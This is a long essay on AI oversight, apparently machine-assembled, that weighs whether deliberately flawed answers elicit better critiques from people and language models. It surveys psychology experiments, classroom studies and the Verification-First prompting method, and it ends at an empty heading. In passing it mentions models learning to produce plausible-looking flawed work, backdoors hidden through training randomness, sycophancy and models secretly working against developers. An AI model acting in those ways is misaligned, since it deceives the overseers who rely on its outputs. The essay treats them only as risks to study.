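# Using deliberately flawed answers to get better critiques in AI oversight

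## The proposal and the argument for it

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces in order to correct, train or restrain the system. This is difficult because the checker has to judge work they might not be able to do. Someone who could never have written a large program still has to say whether it is safe to run. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) states the usual worry that, because people struggle to spot every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay, a model trained on human ratings may learn to produce work that looks good but contains errors its raters miss.

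Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training, and in 2022 Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes both definitions and reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method in production. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike drew the problem as a graph in which AI can do harder tasks as it progresses, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same.

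One proposal is to show a checker, either a person or a model, a wrong answer and ask what is wrong with it, instead of the usual method of asking the question directly. The hope is that this produces a better correction.

A popular version of the idea is Cunningham's law, the saying that the best way to get the right answer on the internet is to post a wrong one. Steven McGeady, a former Intel executive, sent the saying to a New York Times language blog in 2010 and credited it to Ward Cunningham, the inventor of the wiki, with whom he had worked in the 1980s. Cunningham denies suggesting it. For The Outline's *I spent a week being wrong online*, the journalist Kevin Donnellan tested the law and found it "a bit of a stretch", since the forums that corrected him would also have answered a plain question. None of this shows whether flawed answers lead to better critiques. The saying also addresses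 a slightly different question, whether strangers bother to reply. A paid reviewer or a language model replies in any case, so the question for oversight is whether a flawed answer improves the reply.

### Four acts and three kinds of flawed answer

A checker can *answer* a question, *judge* whether a given answer is right, *write a critique* stating what is wrong with the answer, or *correct* the answer by producing a better one. Skill at one of these tasks does not guarantee skill at another.

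Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, illustrate all four with a short story about a quiet king who does all the chores himself and who turns out, in the last line, to be "Minecraft Steve". The task is to summarise the setting, and the answer gives a medieval kingdom. The judgement is that this answer has a flaw, the critique is that it should mention a video game, and the correction adds Minecraft. A reader could easily sense a problem with the summary without working out what it was. Saunders and colleagues consider the gap between judging an answer to be poor and saying why worth measuring in models. A model that detects a flaw but cannot explain it is not much use to the person relying on it. A model or person can also write a better summary without critiquing the first one, so a good correction does not prove that anybody diagnosed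 the error.

Candidate answers, which a checker sees before starting work, also differ. A *planted error* is a mistake that someone deliberately puts into an answer, recording where and what it is. A *natural error* is one that a person or model made without being asked to. An *arbitrary placeholder* is an answer that nobody worked out. Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, suggest "1" for any maths word problem and "Option B" for any multiple-choice question. A placeholder is nearly always wrong in mathematics but will be right about a quarter of the time on a four-option question.

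Natural errors are the ones that matter, but planting errors is useful because nobody has a full list of the natural errors in a piece of work. When a reviewer objects to something, someone has to decide whether the objection is sound, which is the original problem again. Saunders and colleagues had no way to tell a valid critique of a poor answer from a misleading critique of a good one, so they had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they intended.

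### What people want flawed answers for

The most direct use of a deliberately flawed answer is to help someone get the right answer to the question at hand. They use the flawed answer to prompt a better correction, then discard the flawed answer.

Developers can also use flawed answers to train a critic, a model that writes critiques. *LLM Wardens* (2026) lists training models to critique other models' output, for instance in coding, among the main approaches to scalable oversight. Planted errors are convenient for this because the trainer has a record of them and can use it to check which critiques are correct.

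Planted flaws can also be used to measure how well evaluators find problems. In his talk, Leike proposed a randomised trial in which researchers take a real request and response, make a second version of the response with a flaw in it, and show each evaluator only one of the two. Some evaluators work alone and others have an AI assistant, and the trial measures how often they find the flaw. *Tampered ML* (2026) uses planted flaws to test whether models acting as judges can pick out the faulty design for a machine-learning experiment.

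These uses are easy to confuse, but they depend on different assumptions. Measuring reviewers with planted errors works only if finding those errors is evidence of an ability to find real ones. It does not require wrong answers to help anyone think. Prompting does require that, but the wrong answer need not be realistic. A placeholder of "1" resembles no mistake that a mathematician would make, which hardly matters if the final answer is correct.

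### The argument

Set out in full, the case for flawed answers has four premises:

1. Judging a given answer is easier than producing one.
2. Meeting an error prompts checking that direct asking does not.
3. Success on planted errors carries over to natural ones.
4. The gain exceeds the costs, which are errors accepted, false objections and extra time.

**Judging an answer is easier than producing one.** This is obvious for tasks like Sudoku, Jason Wei's example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates but checking a finished grid is trivial. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search, since producing an answer means looking through a vast space of possibilities, while judging means looking at only one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects it with psychologists' distinction between recall and recognition,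 and with P versus NP, the open question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

P versus NP probably supports the argument less than its popularity suggests. It concerns problems that computer scientists single out because their solutions are easy to check, so even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that an essay or a safety assessment is easy to check.

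Leike's essay of December 2022, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, makes the fullest case for the premise that evaluating work is easier than producing it. It applies the premise to sport, smartphones, hiring and academic research, but also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell good ones from bad without a laboratory, and the market fills up with bad ones. The exception that should worry an overseer most is work built to deceive. Someone can hide a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness during training, and a reviewer who does not know this will pass the code. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds a difficulty that arises even without deception. Many oversight methods break a hard question into parts and assume that one person can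 judge each part correctly. But some parts stay hard, such as how much an experiment bears on whether a model is secretly working against its developers, and experts disagree about them.

"Judging" is also ambiguous, since it can mean confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out or looking for flaws without help. In Leike's favourite example, somebody points to a line of code and names an input on which it fails, which makes confirming the bug much easier than finding it would have been. The person who confirms the bug is judging a *critique*. A reviewer who receives a flawed program with no pointer has to find the bug, and a reviewer who wants to approve the program has to be confident that it has no bugs. The premise is strongest for confirming flaws, but flawed answers mostly require people and models to find them.

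**Seeing an error prompts checking.** Wu and Yao propose a mechanism for this in language models. A model that answers directly attends to a problem's obvious conditions and may skip the rest. If it first tries a wrong answer, that answer will violate some condition, and the violation reveals it. Once the model writes that condition down, the condition constrains everything it writes afterwards.

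Their illustration is an old puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though the tempting answer is 10 cents. Suppose the model first has to check whether the ball could cost $1. The bat would then cost $2 and the pair $3 instead of $1.10, and by this point the model has written out both conditions. Nobody is tempted by $1, so on this account the candidate answer need not resemble the mistake it prevents. The account assumes that the model actually does the check, and it predicts no benefit for a model or person who would have written out both conditions anyway.

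**Planted flaws may differ from natural ones.** At Leike's talk, an audience member objected that altering a response may change its statistics, so that an evaluator learns to detect tampering rather than flaws. Leike agreed and added that an AI assistant might be good at recognizing AI-made flaws, which is not the skill anyone wants to measure. Flaws planted by people may not be hard to find. A planted flaw also usually appears alone, whereas *Tampered ML* points out that real research proposals can contain several interacting weaknesses and trade-offs with no clear verdict, and have no flawless version for comparison. The paper therefore treats its scores as optimistic estimates of how reliable such judges would be in practice.

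**The gain exceeds the costs.** A critic shown a wrong answer may accept it. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists anchoring among the distortions in human feedback to AI systems. Anchoring is the tendency for something already seen to influence later judgements. Models have a related weakness in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what a user says or seems to want. The opposite failure is the false objection, a critique that reports an error where there is none. Telling a critic to find the mistake encourages false objections when the answer is correct.

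A count of the errors a checker finds is of little use by itself. Recall is the share of the errors present that the checker finds, so a checker who objects to everything has perfect recall. Measuring precision, the share of reported errors that are real, exposes such a checker.

A little arithmetic shows how the costs bite. Let *x* be the share of answers that are right before review, *c* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer repairs, and *s* the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils. Review raises accuracy only if

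(1 − *x*) · *c* > *x* · *s*.

If 90% of the answers are right and the reviewer spoils 5% of those, the reviewer must repair more than 45% of the wrong ones to improve overall accuracy. A more accurate system leaves less room for false objections.

### What a fair comparison with direct asking needs

Checking a candidate answer takes effort, and that effort alone might explain an improvement. Wu and Yao report that their check-first prompt makes models write roughly 20% to 50% more text. So a person or model asked the question directly should get the same time or computation as one given a candidate answer to check. A person could get the same number of minutes, and a model could answer the question several times and take the most common answer.

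In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on models that revise their own answers and found that studies often broke this rule and similar ones. Some studies compared the revised answer with a first attempt that was weaker than it had to be, or let the model use a search engine only when revising. Others used the correct answers to guide the revision, which nobody could do in real use.

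That last fault, the hidden hint, is the easiest to miss. Someone who knows nothing about the subject will guess the answer to a four-option question correctly 1/4 of the time. If they are told that option B is wrong, three options remain and they will guess correctly 1/3 of the time. Accuracy rises by about 8 percentage points without anyone checking the answers. An experiment that uses the prompt "B is wrong, explain why and give the right answer" would count this gain as a benefit of criticism, although it comes from the hint.

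The hint helps more when there are fewer options. It reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question but is almost no help on an open question with thousands of possible answers.

Repeated attempts raise the accuracy that guessing can reach without any reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculated this effect for five-option questions on which a model's first answers were right 75.8% of the time. Their procedure keeps the right answers and replaces each wrong one with a random guess among the options not yet tried. Accuracy rises to about 82% after one round, 87.9% after two and 100% after four. Any corrector that learns when its answer is wrong has to beat those figures, not just its own first attempt.

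Showing option B *without* a verdict gives no such hint, provided that B is right as often as any other option. Guessing blindly still succeeds 1/4 of the time. So does always rejecting the option shown and guessing among the other three, because this fails in the quarter of cases where B is right and succeeds in a third of the rest. But if the experimenter shows only wrong options, always rejecting the option shown succeeds 1/3 of the time again, and a model that habitually disagrees will look like a careful one. Showing the right option a quarter of the time removes this advantage.

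A candidate answer can also tell the checker much more than that one option is wrong. If someone plants an error in line seven of a correct ten-line proof, the checker gets nine correct lines that a person given only the question does not. Wu and Yao avoid this by using "1" as the candidate, since they wanted any gain to come from verifying and not from information in the candidate. When an error is planted in an otherwise sound solution, the fair control is someone who gets the same ten lines as an ordinary draft and isn't asked to look for a mistake.

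## Are people better at criticising than at producing?

Comparing how well people judge arguments with how well they produce them is hard, because the arguments they judge are usually not ones they would have produced. If a student finds a flaw in a classmate's argument, the classmate may just have argued worse. A cleaner test gives people their own arguments to judge without telling them whose they are. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) ran this test twice in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*.

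### Meeting your own argument as a stranger's

In the first experiment, 237 people recruited online worked through five short logic problems, each a syllogism with one premise left unstated. For each problem, they picked one of five conclusions and explained their choice. They then saw the same problems again, each with a reminder of their earlier answer alongside an answer and argument from "another participant". They could then change their answer.

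One of the five reminders named an answer the participant had never given, while the participant's real answer and argument appeared under the other person's name. The researchers told people who had answered this problem wrongly that they had chosen the right answer, and told those who had answered it correctly that they had chosen the most common wrong one.

The second experiment, with 174 new people, added a step at the start. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then saw the problem again and either justified that answer or changed it, all before the swap. This tested whether people simply do better on a second look, and they did not. On the problem later used for the swap, 141 of 164 people kept their first answer when they had to justify it, and they dropped wrong answers (17%) about as often as right ones (13%).

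The main results cover only the people who did not notice the swap:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who missed the swap | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% | 43% |
| Correct before judging the argument | 41% | 43% |
| Correct after judging the argument | 62% | 64% |

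Participants showed almost no ability to tell their good answers from their bad ones while defending them, but showed some a few minutes later, when they thought the arguments were someone else's. Trouche and colleagues call this selective laziness.

The main weakness is that the table excludes everyone who said they had noticed the swap. When the researchers described it afterwards, 53% of participants in the first experiment and 46% in the second said they had noticed. Those figures are probably too high, since most of these people could not say which problem the researchers had altered. The excluded participants also tended to be better reasoners. In the first experiment, 64% of the people who had answered correctly said they noticed, against 41% of those who had answered wrongly, and in the second the figures were 61% and 30%. The people who remained may also have put less thought into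 their original arguments, which would make those arguments harder to recognise and easier to reject.

The results on problems without a swap are somewhat reassuring. Both the people who noticed the swap and those who didn't gave more correct answers after reading the other argument, and on most problems they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. But the researchers had written those arguments, so this only shows that the better reasoners can judge arguments too, not that they judge their own more strictly when they're attributed to someone else.

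The rise in correct answers is also less impressive than it looks, because the swap assigned the correct answer to everyone who had been wrong and a wrong answer to everyone who had been right. If every participant had ignored the argument and kept the answer they had supposedly given, accuracy would have risen from 41% to 59% in the first experiment, most of the way to the 62% observed, and from 43% to 57% in the second. This is another version of the hidden hint, since the swap narrowed five options to two, one of which was always correct.

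People rejected their own bad arguments about 25 percentage points more often than their good ones, which stubbornness can't explain. That gap is the real evidence for the premise, but it is moderate. People still accepted about a third of their bad arguments and rejected more than 40% of their good ones.

Review raises accuracy only when it corrects more answers than it spoils. At the rates just given, with a reviewer correcting 66% of wrong answers and spoiling 41% of right ones, that happens only if fewer than about 62% of the answers were right to begin with. The same rates would lower the accuracy of a system that is right 90% of the time to about 60%. Reviewers would presumably become more trusting as the system improved, so this is an illustration and not a forecast. The calculation also overstates reviewers' ability, because in these experiments they were given the correct replacement.

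### Why people might judge more strictly than they argue

Hugo Mercier, one of the experimenters, had proposed an explanation with Dan Sperber in 2011, called the argumentative theory of reasoning. According to this theory, reasoning works best in conversation, where people try to convince each other. A speaker can open with a weak argument, because finding the best one for a particular listener takes effort and the listener will point out any flaw that matters. But a listener who accepts weak arguments risks being misled. So it makes sense for people to be lazy when they produce arguments and careful when they evaluate them.

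If this is right, the laziness is selective, since people who were lazy in general would have been as careless with other people's arguments as with their own. Trouche and colleagues contrast their result with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's remark that deliberate reasoning, which he calls "System 2", is often lazy.

Another possible explanation is that people check arguments whose conclusions they disagree with, and that authorship matters little. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people accept most arguments for a conclusion they like and barely distinguish valid ones from invalid ones, a pattern called belief bias. The swap made the argument look like someone else's, but it also made the argument contradict the answer that participants thought they held. Trouche and colleagues acknowledge this and regard producing an argument as one case of agreeing with its conclusion.

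If people read an argument carefully just because it comes from someone else, they would read any flawed answer from an AI system carefully. But if they read carefully only when they disagree, a reviewer who finds a flawed answer plausible will check it about as carelessly as their own work, and plausible errors are the ones an overseer most needs to catch. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, because no participant judged a stranger's argument for the answer they believed they had given.

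People may also favour whatever they believe is theirs, without weighing any argument. The same four researchers tested this directly. In the four experiments of Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw another participant's estimate beside their own and could revise. The researchers measured how far people moved with a standard quantity called the weight of advice:

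weight of advice = |*f* − *i*| / |*a* − *i*|

Here *i* is the initial estimate, *a* the advice and *f* the final estimate. Someone who says 60, hears 80 and moves to 64 has given the advice a weight of 0.2. Ignoring the advice gives 0, adopting it gives 1 and moving halfway towards it gives 0.5.

On ordinary questions, the average weight ranged from 0.16 to 0.23 across the four experiments. The "advice" on these questions was the correct figure, so people moved about a fifth of the way towards it.

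On one or two questions the researchers again swapped the labels. They presented the participant's own earlier estimate as the advice and a different number as the participant's own. The different number was either arbitrary or the participant's estimate for another country. People who missed the swap now gave the advice a weight of 0.22 to 0.39, which was more than before, but they still favoured a number they had never given for that country over the one they had. Hurrying them did not weaken this preference, which suggests that it did not come from reasons they had thought up for "their" number. The researchers attribute it to an evolved default of distrusting what other people say until trust or a good argument overcomes it.

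This loyalty to an assigned answer could explain much of the 56% and 58% rejection rates. It could not explain the gap between good and bad arguments, because people would need some sense of which answer is right to be more loyal to it. The life-expectancy estimates also came without any arguments for participants to criticise.

The two studies have conflicting implications for the design of a review process. If disagreement makes people careful, a reviewer should commit to an answer before seeing the candidate answer. But that reviewer will then give too little weight to a correct candidate. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, whose work the 2018 paper describes, found that people used others' opinions in a largely unbiased way when they could not form their own first.

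None of these participants reviewed an AI system's output, which people may treat differently from a stranger's work. Researchers have also looked for a similar gap in language models, between a model's own errors and errors from elsewhere.

The evidence supports only the narrower claim that, on short problems with a few options, people tell good arguments from bad somewhat better when they oppose the conclusion than when they defend it. They had a rival answer in front of them, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether someone can find the flaw in a long piece of work with no alternative to compare it with.

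### Do incorrect examples help people learn?

Other research often cited in favour of showing people mistakes comes mostly from schools, and it usually measures what people remember or can do on a later test. The swap experiments measured whether people gave a better answer on the spot. These outcomes can differ, because a pupil can repair an error and forget the lesson by the next day, or fail to repair it, read the solution and remember it for months. Prompting a reviewer with a flawed answer depends on immediate repair. Later learning would matter for training reviewers.

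The usual teaching material is the worked example, a problem with its solution written out step by step. An erroneous example has at least one wrong step. *The influence of the order and congruency* describes cascade theory, a common explanation of why erroneous examples might help. In this theory, learners reflect and repair what they know when they reach an impasse, a point where nothing they know gets them further. A wrong step is more likely than a right one to cause an impasse.

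*Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (Adams, McLaren and colleagues, 2014) reports the classroom experiment closest to this question. In it, 208 middle-school pupils studied decimals. One group identified, explained and corrected a fictional student's errors, while the other solved equivalent problems and received feedback. The pupils who criticised did better on a delayed test and were better at judging whether answers were correct. The Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors* adds that the delayed benefit held for pupils of differing ability, and that the pupils who criticised enjoyed the lesson less.

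Other studies with the same kind of comparison found no advantage. In *Targeting fraction misconceptions and reducing high confidence errors in an online tutor* (2024), students who studied a mixture of correct and incorrect examples learned more than students who saw only one kind, but students who solved problems and received corrective feedback did equally well. *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, by Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues, bases its conclusion on undergraduates learning fractions from an online tutor.

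Another design has everyone study examples and varies only whether some are wrong. Durkin (2009), in *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples for Learning*, randomly assigned 74 fourth- and fifth-grade pupils to compare either two correct examples or a correct one with an incorrect one. The pupils who saw incorrect examples learned correct procedures better and remembered more of the key concepts. *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, a later study of the same topic, tested the comparison itself. Pupils who compared incorrect examples directly with correct ones learned no more than pupils who saw them one after the other, and in one case some of those who compared them did worse.

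The best overall estimate comes from Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*. They combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or with problem-solving, and found a real but weak average benefit of *g* = 0.136 standard deviations. At that size, the average learner who studied errors would score higher than about 55% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected with no effect. The average combines both comparisons, but only the one with problem-solving compares criticising with producing.

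Learners benefited more when they had to explain the error or were given an explanation than when there was no explanation. This somewhat supports asking for a critique as well as a verdict. But the finding is less useful to an overseer than to a teacher, because the teacher knows the error and can explain it when the learner fails to.

In mathematics, incorrect examples may even hinder learning. A meta-analysis of 43 studies of worked examples, summarised by Learning and the Brain, found that correct examples worked better when learners saw them without incorrect ones.

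Researchers disagree about how much learners need to know already to benefit from studying incorrect solutions. Große and Renkl's 2007 experiments with probability problems are the usual source for the view that they need to know a fair amount. A mixture of correct and incorrect solutions helped learners with good prior knowledge on unfamiliar problems, but not learners who knew little. Barbieri and Silla (2023), who work on algebra, cite contrary findings that the weakest pupils gained the most.

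Beginners may have more to gain from studying flawed answers because they have more misconceptions to lose, but they are also less likely to find the errors. *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples* (Beege, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) separated errors in a program's syntax from errors in its meaning. Novices rarely detected the errors in meaning, and those errors did not help them learn. Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer's review of 40 studies, summarised in the University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Wrong answers, right learning*, also found that the benefit depends on learners' prior knowledge, the complexity of the task, and the prompts and feedback they get. The summary advises teachers to introduce error analysis as students gain expertise.

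That condition is a problem for scalable oversight, because the reviewer by definition lacks enough expertise, and a flawed answer does little to help someone who cannot see the flaw.

### Making errors on purpose

The psychologists Sarah Wong and Stephen Lim argue that people learn more if they write errors themselves, even with the correct answer in front of them. They called this the derring effect, from "deliberate erring". For example, a student studying the sentence "Bats are mammals that fly" writes that bats are birds that fly, then strikes out "birds" and writes "mammals". In their first experiments, published in 2022, students who did this recalled definitions better than students who copied them and underlined the key ideas.

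*Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration* (Wong, 2023) reports three further experiments, each with 40 undergraduates in Singapore. Every student studied one text on cyclones and one on vaccines, using a different method for each. In the first experiment, the two methods were making and correcting deliberate errors, and writing correct synonyms. On average, students recalled 11.6 of 45 ideas after making errors and 9.1 after writing synonyms, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations (*d* = 0.47).

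The second experiment tested far transfer, which means using an idea in a distant field. For one question, students had to explain controlled burning in forests using what they had learned about vaccines. They scored 2.85 out of 4 after deliberately making errors and 2.23 after writing synonyms.

The third experiment is the most relevant to oversight because it compared making errors with spotting other people's. Each student in the spotting condition received the correct text and a version in which a student from the previous experiment had planted one error in every sentence. They found and corrected each error, then wrote a correct synonym of their own. They scored 2.03 on the transfer test, compared with 2.80 for students who made deliberate errors (*d* = 0.61). They also did no better than the students in the second experiment who had only written synonyms, so spotting and fixing planted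 errors appeared to add nothing.

This is only weak evidence against giving reviewers flawed answers. The students had the correct text beside the faulty one, so they could find errors by comparing the two and didn't have to work out whether a sentence was true. They also had to do two tasks in the time that deliberate erring allowed for one. The study measured how well they later applied ideas about cyclones and vaccines, not how many errors they caught.

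The result also does not contradict the swap experiments, in which people reasoned better about other people's arguments than about their own. Those experiments measured whether people gave up a wrong answer within minutes, whereas Wong measured learning from errors that everybody already knew were errors.

The derring effect is now in doubt. *Erring on the Side of Caution* (Mera, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, 2024) reports the first two attempts to reproduce it outside the original research group, both with methods and analyses fixed in advance. The first followed the original procedure closely. Forty-five students at a British university studied 36 scientific definitions, half by making and correcting errors and half by copying and underlining. Across an immediate test and another two days later, they recalled an average of 38.3% of the definitions they had studied with errors and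 38.1% of those they had copied.

The first experiment may have found no benefit because the definitions were too unfamiliar for students to invent plausible errors. The second experiment therefore used trivia, such as the fact that the sunfish produces more eggs than any other known vertebrate, for which anyone can name a wrong animal. The 46 participants recalled 71.0% of the facts after deliberately making errors and 72.1% after copying. Under the researchers' statistical assumptions, the data in each experiment were five to six times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

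Mera and colleagues consider several explanations. Students in Singapore may be more used to learning from mistakes and may invent better ones. The replications might have missed a real effect, since each had a 20% chance of missing a benefit the size of the smallest one over errorless study in the 2022 paper. Or the original result might have been a false positive. The first derring experiment reported an effect of *d* = 1.30, more than twice the average benefit of testing yourself, which is one of the best-established effects in memory research. Wong and Lim's data are not public, and the replicators asked for them but did not get them. The 2022 paper also excluded 10% of participants for not following instructions, a rule it had not set out beforehand.

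A false positive seems the most likely explanation for the size of the original effect, though two null results can't rule out a smaller effect. Mera and colleagues tested recall against copying but did not repeat the transfer tests or the comparison with spotting errors, so that comparison still rests on a single experiment with 40 people.

The replications also provide evidence on one risk of flawed answers, which is that people may repeat the errors later. In the trivia experiment, 12% of the wrong answers that participants gave for facts they had studied by making deliberate errors were the errors they had invented earlier. With the scientific definitions, it was about 1%. Deliberate errors do reappear in later answers, but not often, at least when the person corrects them straight away.

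The evidence that errors help people learn is stronger for genuine mistakes than for deliberate ones. Many laboratories have found a pretesting effect, in which people guess an answer before they see it, usually get it wrong, and then remember the right one better than if they had only read it. Mera and colleagues suggest that errors may help only when a gap in learners' knowledge makes them curious or surprised, and deliberate errors involve no such gap because learners can already see the answer. A reviewer facing a hard AI answer does have such a gap. But researchers in pretesting experiments then show people the correct answer, and there may be no correct answer to show for work that nobody can reliably check.

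## Giving a model a wrong answer to check before it solves the problem

The closest thing to a direct test of the proposal in language models is Verification-First, a prompting method that Wu and Yao published in November 2025 and later revised. The model gets a question and a candidate answer chosen without solving the problem. It checks that answer, then solves the problem itself. Because the candidate is usually wrong, comparing this method with asking the question directly comes close to measuring whether a flawed answer improves the model's own.

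### How Verification-First works

The prompt gives the problem and a possible answer, without saying whether that answer is right, and tells the model to verify it before thinking step by step to find the correct one. The possible answer is "1" in maths and a random option in multiple-choice questions. In maths, Wu and Yao also write the first words of the model's reply, "If the answer 1 is correct,", which makes the check hard to skip. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, the model completes that sentence by working through both conditions before it proposes its own price.

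Often "1" isn't the right kind of answer. One problem asks for the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3), which are a distance and an angle, and the model took "1" as a claim about the distance and tested that. But checking a program that prints "Hello World" is unlikely to teach a model much about the volume of a sphere, so for coding tasks Wu and Yao let the model answer once and use that answer as the candidate.

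The iterated version repeats this step, discarding the reasoning after each round and presenting only the final answer as the next candidate. Most other methods of repeated revision keep the earlier reasoning in view. On a set of maths problems with a small computation budget, the iterated version beat four alternatives, including majority voting over independent attempts and revision with the full history, which became far less accurate as the history grew.

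Runs that started from the model's own direct answer did worse at first than runs that started from "1", but they soon caught up. Wu and Yao conclude that the checking matters more than the initial answer. They also expect the iterated version to stop improving sooner than voting does, because only the last answer carries over to the next round.

### How much it helped

The main experiments used eight openly available models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH500 contains 500 harder maths problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first when the models were asked directly and then with Verification-First. Wu and Yao did not report every combination.

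| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61.6 → 74.5 | 47.4 → 56.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.0 → 87.2 | 59.8 → 65.6 | 30.8 → 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.9 → 95.8 | 75.6 → 78.8 | 42.4 → 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | – | – | 49.5 → 50.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6 → 60.1 | 23.0 → 31.0 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.1 → 80.2 | 42.2 → 48.6 | 31.4 → 32.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2 → 88.6 | 45.6 → 52.6 | 27.1 → 30.3 |
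| Llama 3.3 70B | – | – | 43.4 → 48.0 |

Every entry improved. As a share of the answers that were initially wrong, the net improvement was 21% to 53% on GSM8K, 10% to 17% on MATH500 and only 2% to 8% on GPQA-Diamond. This pattern fits the proposed mechanism. GSM8K's grade-school problems state all their conditions, so a model that gets one wrong has often overlooked something in the problem. A model that doesn't know the chemistry needed for a GPQA-Diamond question can't learn it by checking a wrong answer.

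The GPQA-Diamond gains are also small in absolute terms, at two to nine questions out of 198. None would be convincing alone, though all six are positive.

The extra output came to 46% more tokens (words or pieces of words) on GSM8K, 37% more on MATH500 and 22% more on GPQA-Diamond.

Wu and Yao also tried commercial models that hide their reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, Verification-First raised GPT-5 Nano's score from 68.8% to 71.7% and GPT-5 Mini's from 75.8% to 79.6%, with about 7% more output. On MATH500, GPT-5 Mini already scored 98.2% and got only two more questions right. Gemini 3 Pro with Verification-First scored 94.9% on GPQA-Diamond, or 188 of the 198 questions. At that level, each question is worth half a percentage point, so the score is better evidence that the method doesn't harm a strong model than that it helps one.

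### The theorem and what it assumes

Wu and Yao also turn their proposed mechanism into a theorem, which rests on three assumptions:

1. A model that answers directly works with only some of the problem's conditions.
2. Checking a wrong candidate exposes a condition that the model would have missed.
3. Once the model has written that condition down, it respects the condition when it solves the problem.

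If all three hold, the model chooses from a smaller set of possible answers and, by the theorem, is more likely to choose the correct one.

The second assumption is harder to meet than it looks. A model could reject a $1 ball by reasoning that the bat costs more than the ball, so the pair would cost more than $2. That reasoning is correct, but it ignores how much more the bat costs, so it doesn't rule out the tempting wrong answer of a 10-cent ball and a $1.00 bat. To reject that answer, the model has to use the exact difference of $1.00. An absurd candidate is safe because nobody believes it, but that also lets a model dismiss it without learning much.

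Narrowing the set of possible answers does not necessarily make the model more accurate. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, a tempting wrong answer 50% of the time and some other wrong answer 10% of the time. Writing down the missing condition rules out the tempting answer. Whether the model is then right more often depends on how much of that 50% shifts to the right answer rather than to other wrong ones.

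| After the tempting answer is gone | Right | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining answers rise in proportion | 80% | 20% |
| They share the 50% equally | 65% | 35% |
| It all goes to other wrong answers | 40% | 60% |
| The check also rules out the right answer | 0% | 100% |

Under the proportional rule, if *p* is the chance of a right answer and *m* is the total probability of the answers ruled out, the new chance is *p* / (1 − *m*). Here that is 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%. The rule is sufficient for improvement but not necessary, because the right answer only has to receive some of the freed probability. But ruling out answers doesn't guarantee that the right answer will receive any of it.

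Models also sometimes misread a condition and rule out the right answer. If this happens in a share *e* of cases, the chance of success becomes (1 − *e*) · *p* / (1 − *m*), which is higher than *p* only when *e* is smaller than *m*. In the example, the check would still help if the model misread the condition in up to half of cases. For a model that is right 95% of the time and gives the tempting error 4% of the time, the check helps only if the model misreads the condition in fewer than 4% of cases.

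The formula also shows that eliminating "1" as an answer can't be what helps. Models almost never answer "1" to these problems unless it's correct, so eliminating it adds almost no probability to the other answers. Any gain has to come from what the model writes while rejecting it.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) asked three small models multiple-choice questions up to 500 times each, with and without a suggested answer. A suggestion raised the log-odds of the named option, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by a roughly constant amount on average, and the probabilities of the other options stayed in about the same ratios to each other. This is some evidence for the proportional rule, at least for suggestions in an option's favour.

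They also told two of the models "the answer is not (X)", which lowered the log-odds of that option by an average of 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. If the other answers keep their ratios, those shifts would cut the tempting error in the example from 50% to 4% with Qwen's shift or 18% with Gemma's, and raise the right answer to 77% or 65%. However, the experimenter must already have checked the option to tell the model it is wrong.

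The same models moved towards a suggested option by at least 2 log-odds units when the user said the suggestion came from a dog. A shift of 2 towards the tempting error would raise its probability from 50% to 88% and leave the right answer below 10%. So a candidate answer can do far more damage if the model leans towards it instead of checking it than if the model checks it carelessly.

### What happens when the candidate changes

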